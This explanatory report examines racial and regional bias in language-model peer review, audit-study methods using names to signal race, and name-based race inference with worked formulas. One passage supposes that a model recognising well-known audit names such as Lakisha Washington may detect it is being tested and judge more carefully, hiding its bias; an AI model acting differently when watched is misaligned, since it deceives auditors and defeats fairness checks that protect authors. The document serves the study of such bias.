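# Racial and regional bias in language models' evaluations of academic work, and the inference of race from author names

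## How language models judge academic work, and what counts as bias

In peer review, researchers assess a piece of work before a journal or conference publishes it. Part of this assessment is now done by large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read a paper and write a review or give a score. They are sometimes given the author's name and institution. A model shows racial bias if it judges the same work differently because of the author's apparent race, meaning the race or ethnicity that a reader or model is likely to attribute to the name. It shows regional bias if it judges the same work differently because of the country or part of the world where the author's institution is located.

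### What a model receives and returns

Someone gives the model instructions, often the reviewer guidelines of the journal or conference, followed by the text of the paper. That text may include the authors' names and affiliations. The model returns comments, and also scores if the instructions require them.

In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026), Verma's team gave six OpenAI models 137 anonymised papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, along with the association's reviewer guidelines. Each model wrote three independent reviews of every paper and scored it from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as originality and overall recommendation. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

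Such leniency complicates any test for bias. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model scores for 50 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Human reviewers gave an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, gave 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the human reviewers (a correlation of 0.62), while the other two models' scores were almost unrelated to the human ranking. A model that gives nearly every paper an 8 has little room to favour one author over another, so finding no bias in its scores is weak evidence that it is fair.

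### Where models review

The largest official use of AI peer review so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which prompted GPT-5 in stages to examine the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then to draft a review, criticise it and revise it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

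The AI reviews at AAAI-26 contained no scores or recommendations, and humans made all the decisions. Still, 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, but reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own.

Other venues use models to give feedback to reviewers or authors, without having them decide on papers. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews, and 27% of those who received it revised them. ICLR 2027 offers authors private comments from a Google tool before submission. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) promise in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that reviewers will not see these comments. Publishers also use AI before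 review begins. Springer Nature has nearly 60 AI tools for tasks that include manuscript screening and editorial evaluation, and its AI-assisted processes supported more than 1.5 million papers in 2025, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature expands use of AI across publishing workflows*.

Some reviewers also use chatbots informally. The best evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which banned some reviewers from using LLMs at all and allowed others limited help. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed them afterwards in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those with limited permission reported at least one use that the rules forbade. ICML reports in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken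 the ban.

Estimates from detection software are also high. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. That figure may be too high, because detectors often mistake human reviews polished by a model for reviews written by one. Informal use makes bias hard to study because only the reviewer knows which model they used, what they asked it to do, and whether they included the title page.

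Models can also score work already in print. This is research assessment, in which universities, funders or governments grade researchers' output.

The pressure to use models for reviewing will probably grow, because their reviews are getting better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, covering 124 papers. The AI reviews did better on every criterion measured and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. However, all the manuscripts were anonymised, so the study did not test how the model treats authors when it knows who they are.

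### What the rules allow

Policies vary widely. Fichtl and colleagues surveyed them in May 2026:

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Panda's *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (2026) explains that Elsevier lets reviewers use private AI tools to improve the language and structure of a report they have written themselves, but they may not paste in any part of the manuscript. Springer Nature's policy is looser. According to *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), reviewers may use AI for support, but they may not put manuscripts into unsecured or public tools or delegate critique or judgement to AI. The journal *Science* had a complete ban on AI use in peer review as of September 2025, according to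 Hoch's *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025).

Most of these rules are motivated by confidentiality and accountability. Hoch lists four risks behind them: leaks of unpublished work, loss of rigour, misrepresentation of who wrote the review, and manipulation by fraudsters. The list does not include bias based on author identity.

### Who sees the names

In single-blind review, the reviewer sees who the authors are, but the authors do not see who the reviewer is. In double-blind review, neither sees the other's identity. AAAI (2026) uses double-blind review, so authors leave names, affiliations and funding acknowledgments out of the paper and refer to their own earlier work in the third person.

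AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) states that the AAAI-26 system likewise had access only to the anonymous PDF. An author's name could therefore influence the review only if it leaked. The organisers' checks found several papers with identifying acknowledgments or links to websites that named the authors. Preprints can also reveal names, because AAAI allows authors to post a named version online while the anonymous one is under review. AAAI tells human reviewers not to search for the named version, but a reviewer's own chatbot with web search doesn't have this instruction unless the reviewer supplies it.

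Double-blind rules do not protect authors in single-blind journals or in research assessment, where their names are on the first page of the published article. A model's input is most likely to identify the author in these settings.

### Five attributes that are easy to run together

"Where an author comes from" can mean several things, and these may differ for the same person. For example, Kenji Tanaka, an invented researcher, grew up in São Paulo in a family of Japanese descent and now works at a small, little-known college in Germany.

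| Attribute | Tanaka's case | What the title page reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Japanese descent | The name suggests it |
| Nationality | Brazilian | Nothing, and the name invites a wrong guess |
| Region | Germany | The affiliation states it |
| First language | Portuguese | Nothing, though phrasing in the paper may give hints |
| Institutional prestige | Low | The affiliation shows it, if the reader knows the college |

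If a model scores Tanaka's paper lower with his name on it than without, it may be responding to an Asian name. Or it may have wrongly inferred that he is a Japanese citizen or that his first language is Japanese. Comparing the two scores doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The affiliation line poses a different problem because it indicates both country and institutional prestige, a university's standing as usually measured by rankings. A model that favours rich countries would raise Tanaka's score because the college is in Germany, while one that favours famous universities would lower it because the college is not famous. If a model did both, the effects could cancel out, and a test that only added or removed the whole line would miss both. A test therefore has to vary country and prestige separately to show which of them a model responds to.

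### What counts as bias

Bias here means a change in the judgement of a paper when only the author's identity changes. Audit studies measure this by presenting identical work under different identities.

A little notation helps to separate bias from something that looks like it. Write S(x, a) for the average score that a model gives to text x when the author line shows identity a. It has to be an average, because the same model can give the same paper a different score on a second run. For one paper, the bias between identities a and b is

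S(x, a) − S(x, b)

and for a set of papers it is the mean of that difference.

Now compare two groups of real authors, A and B, each under their own identity. The gap between their average scores splits into two parts:

gap = [mean of S(x, a) − S(x, b) over A's papers] + [mean of S(x, b) over A's papers − mean of S(x, b) over B's papers]

The first bracket is bias. The second compares the two groups' texts under a single identity, so it reflects differences in the work as the model judges it. In an invented example, group A's papers average 6.5 and group B's average 6.0, a gap of 0.5. When the model scores A's papers again under B's identity, they average 6.4. Bias accounts for 0.1 of the gap and the texts for the other 0.4. The split can't be known without the second run, so a gap in average scores between countries is not in itself a measure of bias.

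Even when names are hidden, a model could disadvantage a whole region through how it judges the text. It might mark down the English of people who write it as a second language, or find a problem less significant because it matters mainly outside the countries that dominate its training data. This fault needs a different remedy from a reaction to the names themselves, and calling both "bias" makes the evidence harder to interpret.

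This definition also implies that checking reviews one at a time can miss bias. At AAAI-26, a second model, o4-mini, read each finished review without the paper and flagged judgements that might reflect bias by gender, geography or other factors. The organisers then inspected the flagged reviews by hand. AAAI also responded to worries about linguistic and geographic bias by saying that senior committee members would look for statements that indicated it. These checks would catch a disparaging remark about an author's country, but not a review that was only somewhat harsher than the same paper would have received under another name. Bias of that kind can be detected only by comparing the two reviews, because nothing in the wording of either one reveals it.

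### Is affiliation evidence?

Some would argue that it is reasonable for a reviewer to consider an author's affiliation. A paper never contains everything a reviewer would like to know, such as whether the team ran the experiment as described or how carefully it handled the data. On this view, good practice is more likely at a selective institution with good equipment and close supervision, so a reviewer who ignores the affiliation is discarding evidence.

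The reply is that giving credit for an institution largely counts the same thing twice. If strong institutions produce better designs and cleaner proofs, the reviewer can see and credit those in the paper itself. Extra credit for the institution rewards them again, and it puts an excellent paper from an obscure college at a disadvantage because of the average quality of other people's work. King and Worthington briefly support this view when they include, among the known worries about AI review, models that unfairly favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame.

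The strength of each argument depends on how much of a paper's quality can't be judged from its text. This is almost none for a mathematical proof but may be a good deal for a laboratory study.

An experiment with identical texts separates the effect of an affiliation from differences between papers. When a researcher puts two different affiliations on the same paper, the data, methods and laboratory work are the same under both. The affiliation carries no information about that paper because the researcher chose it, so any change in score measures the weight the model gives to the affiliation. However, the model has no way to detect that the affiliation is arbitrary, so the result does not prove that the same weight would make its scores less accurate on real submissions, where institution and quality may well be correlated.

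There is no similar defence for using race, because an institution selects, trains and supervises its researchers, while an author's ethnicity plays no such role. Region is harder to exclude, because a model allowed to consider an author's affiliation will usually see the country along with the university.

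## How audit studies use names to signal race

Social scientists developed the method for audit studies of race while studying hiring. They answered job advertisements with invented applications, varied the applicant's name and counted the replies. A name chosen to suggest a race, ethnicity, gender or nationality is called a name signal. Tests of language models use the same design, so they have its strengths and its known faults.

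### The Boston and Chicago experiment

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) set the pattern for later audit studies. In 2001 and 2002, the researchers answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with applications from invented people, half with distinctively white names and half with distinctively Black names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan took first names from the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They compared how common each name was among Black and white babies and kept those with the most lopsided ratios. Tamika, for example, was 284 times as common among Black babies as among white babies. Because people may not recognise a name that is distinctive in the records, the researchers also had 30 people in public places in Chicago judge each name as white, African-American,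 other or impossible to tell. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which failed this check despite being distinctively Black in the birth records.

The final list had 36 first names, nine for each combination of race and gender. Some signaled race much more clearly than others. Everyone who judged the name Latoya identified it as Black, but only about two thirds of those who judged Neil or Brendan identified it as white. The researchers reinforced the signal with surnames, such as Walsh and Baker for white applicants and Washington and Jackson for Black ones.

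The researchers started with real résumés from two job websites. They removed the names and contact details and changed the schools and employers so that they could use Boston résumés in Chicago and vice versa. Before assigning new names, they sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality, then added details such as honours, volunteer work or a certificate to the better ones. The higher-quality résumés showed an average of 8.3 years of experience, compared with 7.4 for the others, and fewer gaps in employment. Nearly the same share of each group listed a college degree.

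Most employers received four different résumés, two of each quality. One of each pair got a Black name at random. In total the researchers sent 4,870 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. White names received a callback 9.65% of the time and Black names 6.45%, or roughly 235 callbacks against 157. There are two ways to express the gap:

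difference = 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.20 percentage points

ratio = 9.65 / 6.45 = 1.50

Résumés with Black names received about three fewer callbacks per hundred applications than résumés with white names. White applicants got about 50% more callbacks, so they needed to send about 10 résumés for each one, compared with about 15 for Black applicants. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience.

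Few individual employers treated the two groups differently, so the pattern appears only across many decisions. In 83% of cases, no applicant got a callback. Of the employers who did treat the groups differently, 111 favoured the white applicants and 46 favoured the Black applicants.

A better résumé seemed to help white applicants more than Black applicants. The callback rate rose from 8.50% to 10.79% for white applicants, a gain of 2.29 points, and from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black applicants, a gain of 0.51. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that employers pay less attention to the credentials of applicants with Black names. This finding is much less secure than the overall gap in callbacks. The two gains differ by 1.78 points, and a rough calculation from the published rates gives that difference a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily have produced it. A second measure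 of quality, based on the résumé features that predicted callbacks, gave gains of 6.42 points for white applicants and 3.23 for Black applicants, but that difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard either.

Callback rates also varied between names within a group. For Black women they ran from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, and for white women from 7.9% for Emily to 13.1% for Carrie and Kristen. Much of this variation is noise, because each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. The differences were larger than chance would explain only among Black women's names. An experimenter who had used just Ebony and Emily would have found a gap favoring the Black name, so an audit needs many names for each group.

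### What a name conveys besides race

Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, the gap is an effect of the names and can't be explained by differences between the résumés. This doesn't prove that the gap is an effect of race, because a name may also lead an employer to guess at the applicant's upbringing, age or religion.

The distinction is easier to see in symbols. Let Y(r, o) be the chance of a callback when the employer believes the applicant's race is r and holds other beliefs o about them. Suppose a Black name prompts the other beliefs o₁ and a white name prompts o₂. The experiment measures Y(Black, o₁) − Y(white, o₂), which has two parts:

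effect of the name = [Y(Black, o₂) − Y(white, o₂)] + [Y(Black, o₁) − Y(Black, o₂)]

The effect of a name is the sum of the effect of perceived race, with all other beliefs held fixed, and the effect of everything else the name suggests. Randomly assigning names identifies only this sum.

The second bracket disappears if both names prompt the same beliefs about everything except race. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call this condition information equivalence. It often fails, because people who learn one fact about a situation infer others that usually go with it.

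Their main example comes from international relations. They asked Americans whether they would support an attack on an unnamed country about to build a nuclear weapon. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They also asked what people believed about ten features the basic scenario did not mention, including the country's region, wealth, religion and alliances. The two groups differed on all ten, and people who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Any difference in their support for an attack could therefore reflect beliefs about alliances or religion as well as beliefs about democracy. People were still less willing to attack a democracy in a version of the scenario that removed most of these differences in belief, so a failure of information equivalence makes the cause of an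 effect uncertain but does not show that the suspected cause is absent.

### Do distinctively Black names signal social class?

In name audits, the main worry about confounding is that names may signal social class as well as race. An employer might reject an applicant named Latoya because the name suggests a poor family, but treat a Black applicant whose name doesn't suggest poverty like anyone else.

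These names are linked to class. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, found that names had become a strong signal of socio-economic status among Black Americans born in the previous two decades. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, this link strengthened sharply in the 1970s, the decade from which Bertrand and Mullainathan took the names for their study.

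Their own figures show how much the names exaggerate the class difference. Among girls born in Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 84% of white girls and 70% of Black girls had mothers who had finished high school, a gap of 14 points. For girls with the names used in the experiment, the figures were 92% and 61%, a gap of 31 points. The exaggeration was smaller for boys.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had assigned home addresses at random, so one of their two main tests of the class explanation was whether a good neighbourhood offset a Black name. Applicants from richer, whiter or better-educated areas did get more callbacks, but Black applicants gained no more from such an address than white applicants did. If employers had mainly been reacting to a presumed poor background, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than white ones.

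The other test compared names within each group. If class drives callbacks, names whose bearers have better-educated mothers should get more of them. Instead, the correlation was negative in all four groups, ranging from −0.03 for white men to −0.60 for Black men. Leroy, for instance, received more callbacks than Jamal, although 74% of mothers who chose Jamal had finished high school, compared with 53% for Leroy. None of these correlations was statistically significant, however. With nine names in a group, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.7 in size to be significant, so the test could have detected only a very strong effect of class.

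It also relied on the true backgrounds of people with each name, but employers react to what they believe about those backgrounds. Crabtree and colleagues make this objection in their 2022 paper, *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, noting that people often misperceive economic reality. They tested the usual assumption that racially distinctive names differ only in perceived race. In five surveys with more than 11,000 respondents in total, they found that the names also signal class.

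Fryer and Levitt found that a distinctively Black name had no negative effect on life outcomes after accounting for background. They argued that this is compatible with the résumé results. An audit records the response to a single application, and life outcomes depend on much more.

These objections bear more on why an audit found unfair treatment than on whether it did. A reviewer who marks down a paper because the author's name suggests a poor family is still judging the author instead of the work. But the finding would then not generalise to most Black authors, because their names carry no such suggestion. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reports that in New York State, only 18.9% of Black children born between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did.

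### Choosing and checking the names

Gaddis showed why it is difficult to signal race with Black names that don't also suggest a low social class. He used New York birth records to find names that were equally likely to belong to Black children but differed in class. About 92% of children called DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, but 13% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of Jabaris'. He then asked 7,881 people in an online survey which race or ethnicity they associated with such names.

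People recognised the names favoured by the least-educated Black mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those favoured by the most-educated. Adding a surname changed the average recognition rate for Black first names from 75.0% to 82.5% if the surname was typically Black and to 66.5% if it was typically white.

The names that signal race most clearly are also the ones most closely tied to low status. Switching to higher-status names makes race harder to recognise, which makes an audit underestimate racial bias. Suppose that reviewers score an author 3 points lower on a 100-point scale whenever they believe the author is Black, and that they treat a Black author as white if they don't recognise the name as Black. An audit would find a gap of about 2.8 points with names that 91.8% of reviewers recognise, but only 1.8 points with names that 59.5% recognise. Class has no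 effect on scores in this example, but someone comparing the two results might conclude that it explained a third of the bias.

Gaddis found 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. More than a third had reused names from the Boston and Chicago experiment or from a popular later list, and fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. He suggests that this may explain some conflicting results. For example, three teams ran similar hiring audits of for-profit college degrees at about the same time, and the one that signalled race only through surnames, with generic or typically white first names, found no racial discrimination.

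In 2023, Crabtree and other researchers published lists of validated names, so experimenters no longer have to guess how people will read a name. But even a validated name doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) shows that the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to a particular race also depends on who lives around them. Similarly, in an author line, the surname Lee may suggest a different race beside a university in Alabama than beside one in Seoul.

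Another approach is to state the facts that readers would otherwise guess. Dafoe and colleagues tried this with a scenario about a welfare applicant named either Emily or Latoya. When the description gave only her name and the number and ages of her children, readers formed different beliefs about the two women. Adding an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker made those beliefs more alike on matters such as work experience and criminal convictions. Readers' beliefs still differed by name on whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

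In a test of paper reviewing, an experimenter could similarly give every author the same university and job title. The reader then couldn't infer a worse institution from the name, but could still infer the author's first language or nationality. The experimenter could specify those too, though a title page that listed them would look strange.

The technique that worked best in the democracy study can't be applied to race. The researchers described a fragile democracy whose president either survived an assassination attempt or died, after which a military dictatorship took over. Because the outcome looked accidental, readers had little reason to infer much else from it. No comparable accident could determine a person's race, so a name audit can narrow down the explanations for a gap but can't isolate race completely.

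### More names and many more employers

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, is the largest hiring audit to follow this design, and it had far more data for checking whether the choice of name mattered. Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers sent about 84,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send eight applications to every job, in pairs with a Black name on one and a white name on the other.

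"Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers" used the first names from the earlier Boston and Chicago experiment and added ten more for each combination of race and gender, drawn from a database of speeding tickets in North Carolina. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who had it were of one race. Combining these first names with distinctive surnames from the census gave about 500 full names per group, and no two applications to the same company shared a name.

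Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Whether this gap is much smaller than the one in 2001 and 2002 depends on how one measures it. The table also includes an experiment described in the University of Virginia's *African Americans Are Less Likely to Receive Responses to Emails, Study Finds*, in which researchers emailed 250,000 Americans in early 2020 asking them to complete a short survey.

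| Experiment | White names | Black names | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 1.50 |
| Applications to 108 large firms, 2019–21 | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 1.09 |
| Emails to the public, 2020 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.2 | 1.14 |

The gap at the large firms is about two thirds of the earlier one when measured as a difference, but less than a fifth when measured by how far the ratio exceeds 1, mainly because these firms contacted far more applicants of both races. The email experiment has the smallest difference but a higher ratio than the one at the large firms. Reporting only one measure can make the same bias look large or trivial. The same choice arises when a model accepts or rejects papers. For review scores, the difference is the better measure because a scale from 1 to 10 has no true zero, so a ratio of two scores means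 little.

With around 1,100 applications per first name, the sample also allows a better test of the role of social class than the 2004 study did. Kline and colleagues compared contact rates between first names of the same race and sex whose bearers come from different family backgrounds, and found no more variation than chance would produce. They concluded that the names mainly convey race and gender. This makes class a less likely explanation for most of the gap, but it doesn't exclude a modest effect, because each name's contact rate still has a standard error of more than a percentage point.

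The audit also found that discrimination varied widely among employers. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, and expected no more than about one of these to be a false positive. Most other firms showed only mild bias, so the average gap describes few firms well.

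### When the reader is a language model

Testing a language model removes some of the practical limits on these experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé under two names without revealing the experiment, so they had to compare averages over many résumés. A model that starts each session afresh retains nothing from the earlier version, so an experimenter can give it one paper under two names, repeat this thousands of times, and measure the bias for that paper. Averaging over n runs reduces the random variation in a score by a factor of √n.

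Running a model more times does not make up for a short list of names or papers. Ten thousand runs with Emily and Ebony would measure the effect of those two names very precisely but would reveal little about Black and white names in general, because the effect varies from name to name. A result for one model also may not hold for the next, since one model is more like one of the 108 companies than like the whole labour market.

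A model may also not associate names with the same races that people do. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers in language technology use names to stand for race and gender, and separates two uses that researchers often confuse. Names are often a poor way to estimate how a real person identifies, but some work better for studying how others perceive a name. An audit needs names only for the second use, but when it tests a model, the associations that matter are the model's, and a survey of Americans is only indirect evidence of those. Researchers can prompt the model for the race it associates with each name, though its answers may not match the associations that affect its scores.

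Gautam and colleagues also criticise applying American racial categories and name data to places where they make little sense. This is a particular problem in academic publishing, where authors come from all over the world. Comparing Lakisha with Emily tests only one of the many contrasts a journal would need.

Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested. Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones are example names in one of the best-known papers on discrimination, and dozens of later studies reused its list, so the model's training data very probably includes them. If the model associates these names with tests of racial bias, it may judge them more carefully than it would an ordinary Black author, and the audit would then understate the bias. Less familiar names that have passed a recognition test reduce this risk. Audits of academic work also need to check whether an invented author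 shares a name with a real scholar, because that person's reputation may affect the model's response.

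## Inferring race from the names of real authors

An experimenter who invents an author picks a name to signal a race. Real papers come with names but no record of the authors' race, so researchers must estimate it from the names before they can test whether a model scores Black or Asian authors lower. This method, called name-based race inference, usually gives each person a probability for each racial group.

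Researchers routinely use tools that infer ethnicity from names. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of the names that language models invent when they attribute papers, ran 715,837 surnames from real papers through a classifier with 12 ethnic categories. The invented names had nearly the same ethnic mix as the real ones. Chinese names, for instance, accounted for 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of the real ones. The classifier has categories for Italian, Korean and Vietnamese names but none for African or African American names, so researchers can't use it to study Black authors.

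### From names to probabilities

The main American source is a census table that gives, for each surname, the share of its bearers who identify with each racial group. The 2010 version lists 162,253 surnames and covers about 90% of the population. For given names, researchers have often used a much smaller table of 4,250 names from mortgage applications, on which applicants report their race. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, give some sample rows:

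| Name | Source | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee (family) | Census | 43.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Washington (family) | Census | 0.3% | 91.6% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Rodriguez (family) | Census | 0.6% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 4.8% |
| Andy (given) | Mortgages | 38.8% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 53.2% |

Bayes's rule combines the two names:

P(race | given, family) ∝ P(race | family) × P(race | given) / P(race)

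The symbol ∝ means that the results for all the groups still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The rule divides by the group's share of the population because both probabilities on the right already include that share, so multiplying them counts it twice. The rule assumes that, among people of the same race, the family name carries no information about the given name.

For an author called Andy Lee, the two halves come from different populations. White people make up 66.1% of the census table but 82.6% of the mortgage table, and Black people 12.4% and 4.2%. The division should remove the population share contained in the given-name figure, so it has to use the mortgage shares:

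Asian: 0.438 × 0.388 / 0.063 = 2.70

Black: 0.169 × 0.016 / 0.042 = 0.06

Hispanic: 0.020 × 0.064 / 0.069 = 0.02

White: 0.373 × 0.532 / 0.826 = 0.24

These add up to 3.02, so Andy Lee has an 89% probability of being Asian, 8% of being white, 2% of being Black and 1% of being Hispanic. Neither name alone gives an Asian probability above 44%, but each is far more common among Asian Americans than among Americans in general, and the rule treats them as separate evidence. Averaging the two rows would give 41% Asian and 45% white. Kozlowski and colleagues tested weighted averages that favour the more informative name. These work well for Andy Rodriguez, whose surname is enough to infer race, but no average can raise Andy Lee's Asian probability above 44%.

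Mistakenly using the census shares in the division would barely change the Asian probability, to 91%, but would cut the Black probability from 2.1% to 0.6%. Even the correct calculation assumes that, within each race, a given name is as common among mortgage applicants as among other people. This is doubtful, because names vary with social class and poorer people apply for fewer mortgages.

The result also applies to Americans in general named Andy Lee, not specifically to academics. Kozlowski and colleagues estimate that about 24.5% of US-based first authors are Asian, compared with 5.0% of the population. Adjusting the calculation for all four groups' estimated shares of authors raises the probability that Andy Lee is Asian to 98%.

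### Adding an address

American regulators and researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a home address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The last term is the share of a group's national population that lives in the area. For example, a hypothetical neighbourhood might be home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Asian, Hispanic and white residents but 6 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Knowing that someone called Lee lives there raises the probability that they are Black from 17% to 55%.

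BISG needs a table of surnames by race and the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. Few countries outside the United States have either, and France prohibits collecting racial data. Where such tables exist, American racial categories may not suit the population. The method also works poorly for American academics, because a paper gives the university's address, not the author's home address, and universities recruit from far beyond their own neighbourhoods.

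BISG's errors also depend on how rich an area is. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared BISG's labels with the race North Carolina voters reported. BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest, because it tends to label Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. This is a problem for studies of professors, who tend to live in richer areas.

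### What a cut-off does to the count

Many studies turn the probabilities into a single label. With a cut-off of 90%, every Washington counts as Black, every Rodriguez as Hispanic, and every Lee is excluded. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this practice on 1.6 million US-based first authors of articles from 2008 to 2019.

The researchers first checked 300 authors by hand, 25 for each combination of four racial groups and three probability bands: 70–79%, 80–89% and 90–100%. Two people looked up each author's photograph, website and CV and judged how others would perceive the author's race. Labels for Asian and white authors were mostly right in every band. Hispanic labels became accurate only at 80% and above. Many Black labels in the lowest band were wrong or could not be confirmed, and Black labels became more reliable only at 90% and above.

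Raising the cut-off changes who remains in the study. In the census surname table, cut-offs of 70% and 80% over-represent white and Hispanic people and under-represent Black people. A 90% cut-off also greatly over-represents Asian people and still under-represents Black people. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied the 90% cut-off to the authors, all seven versions of the method severely undercounted Black authors.

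This happens because Black and white Americans share many surnames, partly because enslavers imposed their own names on the people they enslaved. The census counted about 117,000 Black people called Lee and 162,000 called Washington. A 90% cut-off identifies the Black Washingtons but misses the Black Lees, and a 95% cut-off misses both. Assigning everyone their most likely race is no better, because it classifies all 117,000 Black Lees as Asian.

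Kozlowski and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the whole distribution, so that an author called Lee counts as 0.438 of an Asian author, 0.169 of a Black author and so on. This doesn't establish any one person's race, but it makes the totals more accurate. In *lBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found the same with Florida voters, who report their race when they register. Assigning each voter to the most likely group overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

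The fractions still come from the general population. Black people probably make up a smaller share of authors than of Americans as a whole, so an author called Lee is less likely to be Black than the table implies. Fractional counts should therefore overstate the number of Black authors and understate the number of Asian authors.

About 10% of Americans have a surname that the census table doesn't list, according to Dasanaike and Imai's *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). About 774,000 of the articles that Kozlowski and colleagues studied had a first author with such a surname. Assigning these authors the national average racial distribution would add too many Black and Hispanic authors and too few Asian ones, so Kozlowski and colleagues advise using the average for authors in the same dataset whose surnames are listed.

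### Who gets the wrong label

In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) asked academic authors their race, whereas judging race from photographs measures how others perceive an author. The researchers emailed nearly 140,000 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) took the survey. They then ran the authors' names through four tools for inferring race.

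The best tool was wrong for 14% of authors and the worst for 53%, even though Lockhart and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if any part of it matched any category the author had chosen. The best tool mislabelled fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but between 55% and 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "other". Its overall error rate was as low as 14% mainly because most of the sample was white.

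Errors also varied within groups. Of the women whose race the tool got wrong, 15% had published under more than one surname, compared with 7% of the men, which is consistent with the idea that taking a spouse's surname may lead to errors. Errors were also associated with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian authors, but the paper is inconsistent about which direction applies to which group. With so many comparisons, p-values of about 0.016 are weak evidence. If the pattern is real, no single correction for "Black authors" would work, because the tool would fail to identify some groups of Black authors more often than others.

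### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose that a study compares groups A and B, whose true average scores are μ_A and μ_B. Let PPV_A, the positive predictive value, be the share of people labelled A who really are A, and define PPV_B in the same way. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, mislabelled people score like anyone else in their true group:

average of those labelled A = PPV_A × μ_A + (1 − PPV_A) × μ_B

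average of those labelled B = PPV_B × μ_B + (1 − PPV_B) × μ_A

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed gap = true gap × (PPV_A + PPV_B − 1)

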